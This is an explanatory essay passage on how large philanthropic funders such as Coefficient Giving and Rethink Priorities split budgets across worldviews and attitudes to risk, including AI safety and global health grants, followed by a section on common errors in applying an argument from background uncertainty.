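Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a version of proportional division. The grantmaker, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, divides its money among four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about how to do good. These centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview rather than by comparing them on one scale, though it has no precise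 formula. It accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors, or donors convinced of one worldview, can reasonably concentrate their giving.

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists should aim for maximum expected impact and can take larger risks than investors, because there is "no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt". This is a good answer to a trustee who worries about wasting money, but a weaker one to someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out. She is concerned about humanity rather than the foundation's finances, and for humanity extinction is about the closest equivalent to bankruptcy.

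Funding for both safe grants and long shots has grown quickly, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

| Grants committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
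| GiveWell, all grants | – | $418 million | Probably near or above $1 billion |

With its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, Coefficient Giving is putting roughly equal sums into AI safety and some of the safest grants available. This does not show that it finds the two worldviews equally credible. It says it is increasing AI safety funding because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects new donors and organisations need time to hire before they can use larger sums. It gives the second reason for global health too, and calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge.

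Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledges that the expected money may never arrive, because it depends on volatile assets and on how much of them their owners give away. The grantmaker prefers to act now and correct course later. Two of its leaders disagree about whether a grant's lower risk has value in itself. One sees GiveWell's grants as a modestly valuable form of diversification because they are better evidenced than Coefficient Giving's riskier policy and research grants. The other thinks the ordinary comparison of cost-effectiveness already accounts for this benefit.

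Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* makes attitudes to risk explicit. A user represents worldviews, which include these attitudes, as delegates who agree on how to divide a budget. The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund is similar. It uses 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights, treatment of the far future and attitude to risk. It scores every fund under each worldview, then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more.

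The model launched in May 2026 with nine methods for combining worldviews. It now has six, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*. Each method allocates the whole budget, and the final split is the average of these allocations, weighted by how much the researchers trust each method. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that such methods "profoundly disagree" about what to do even when they start from the same beliefs and facts. Averaging them is a reasonable response, but the weights are a further judgement. One could ask how to choose the weights, then how to choose the method for choosing them, and so on without end.

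The largest stakes can dominate this model too. A staff member explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that any meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away gives the catastrophic-risk funds very large scores. The model limits this by including worldviews that give the far future no weight. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* also favours bargaining methods, which split the budget as if the worldviews were negotiating, partly to prevent one extreme view from determining how the whole budget is spent.

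According to the same page, the fund doesn't give everything to AI risk partly because even a small amount of risk aversion, or of doubt about whether we can predict the far future, favours a more diversified portfolio. Whether this is right about risk aversion depends on the kind. The model uses difference-making risk aversion, which takes a distribution of each fund's own cost-effectiveness and marks it down for a chance of having no impact or doing harm. A donor who is averse to risk in the world's total value might have to favour the AI fund more than these scores suggest, because the calculation leaves out background value.

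Uncertainty about whether hens can suffer lowers the score for helping them under one kind of risk aversion and raises it under the other. Rethink Priorities treats helping an animal that may not be able to suffer as a gamble, so difference-making risk aversion counts against it. But if hens do suffer, the world is much worse than we thought, which gives a donor who is averse to bad worlds an extra reason to help them. The 2023 results showed this effect for cage-free campaigns.

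Another of the model's attitudes to risk gives less weight to the top 2.5 per cent of outcomes. Rethink Priorities calls the cut-off a judgement call and says a different one would have changed the results. Such a rule can sensibly protect against a faulty simulation that produces a few absurdly high values. As an attitude to risk, however, it penalises any grant whose benefits come almost entirely from a small chance of success. Unlike the threshold that Tarsney derives, its cut-off also stays the same however uncertain the value of the rest of the universe is.

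When the fund launched, a commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that this could affect the many inputs they had to judge for themselves. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, replied that no group in the field is unbiased, which is why his organisation publishes its assumptions. Rethink Priorities is also less confident about how to divide money among the nuclear, biological and AI funds than about the rest of its allocation.

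None of these accounts of how Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities allocate money relies on the argument from background uncertainty. Coefficient Giving has little need for it, since it already aims for high expected impact and diversifies because it is unsure about values. Rethink Priorities could use it, but only for worldviews that are risk-averse about the state of the world. The rapid growth of AI safety funding in 2026 is therefore not evidence that large funders have accepted the argument.

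### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat dominance permitting the safe option as a reason to choose it, as in a memo that recommends nets solely because a long shot failed the dominance test. Failing the test means only that some possible attitude to risk would justify refusing the grant, and the funder may not have that attitude. For example, dominance permits either option in the $100 million choice at an IQR of 10⁹ LE. Even the cautious funder with the capped utility function x ÷ (10¹⁰ + |x|) should choose the AI safety programme here, because its s/p of 2 × 10⁹ is well below her limit of about 10¹⁰.

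Some advocates count all cosmic uncertainty as if it were independent of the value of human survival. The usual sign is an IQR of 10²⁰ LE or more that comes from multiplying the possible number of alien civilizations by the possible value of each. A funder can check for this in a spreadsheet by changing one assumption, such as whether digital minds are conscious or whether advanced civilizations treat their members well, and seeing whether the background and the value of human survival both change. If they do, she should hold that assumption constant before measuring the spread. If the IQR then falls from 10²⁰ to 10¹² LE, it is still wide enough for most AI safety grants, but an IQR of 10⁹ LE is not.

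Uncertainty about distant galaxies does not make it irrational for a donor to want to be sure that her money helped somebody. Her caution is about her own impact, not the total value in the universe, so a fundraiser would be wrong to use the argument against it. Foundations can also confuse the two if they score each grant on its own results, with a penalty for failure, and then describe this as caution about the world.

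The most serious error is to use the argument to justify a grant with a weak causal story. Suppose an organisation asks for $2 million, which would save 400 people if spent on nets. If the funder's IQR is 10¹² LE, the project dominates nets as long as it has about a one in two billion chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can show that the chance is smaller than that, so almost any project with "AI" in its title will seem to pass. Signs of this error are a proposal that spends far more space on the size of the future than on how the work lowers the risk, or a probability that someone has plainly chosen to clear the threshold.

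A project that barely passes at that IQR is also very poor by the standards of its own field. It costs about $360 billion per basis point, nearly 800 times Grilo's median, so the same $2 million would do far more in an ordinary AI safety grant. If the project has even a small chance of making extinction more likely, the threshold no longer applies. The funder should therefore first ask what the project will produce, who will use it, which catastrophe this will make less likely, and what would happen without the money.
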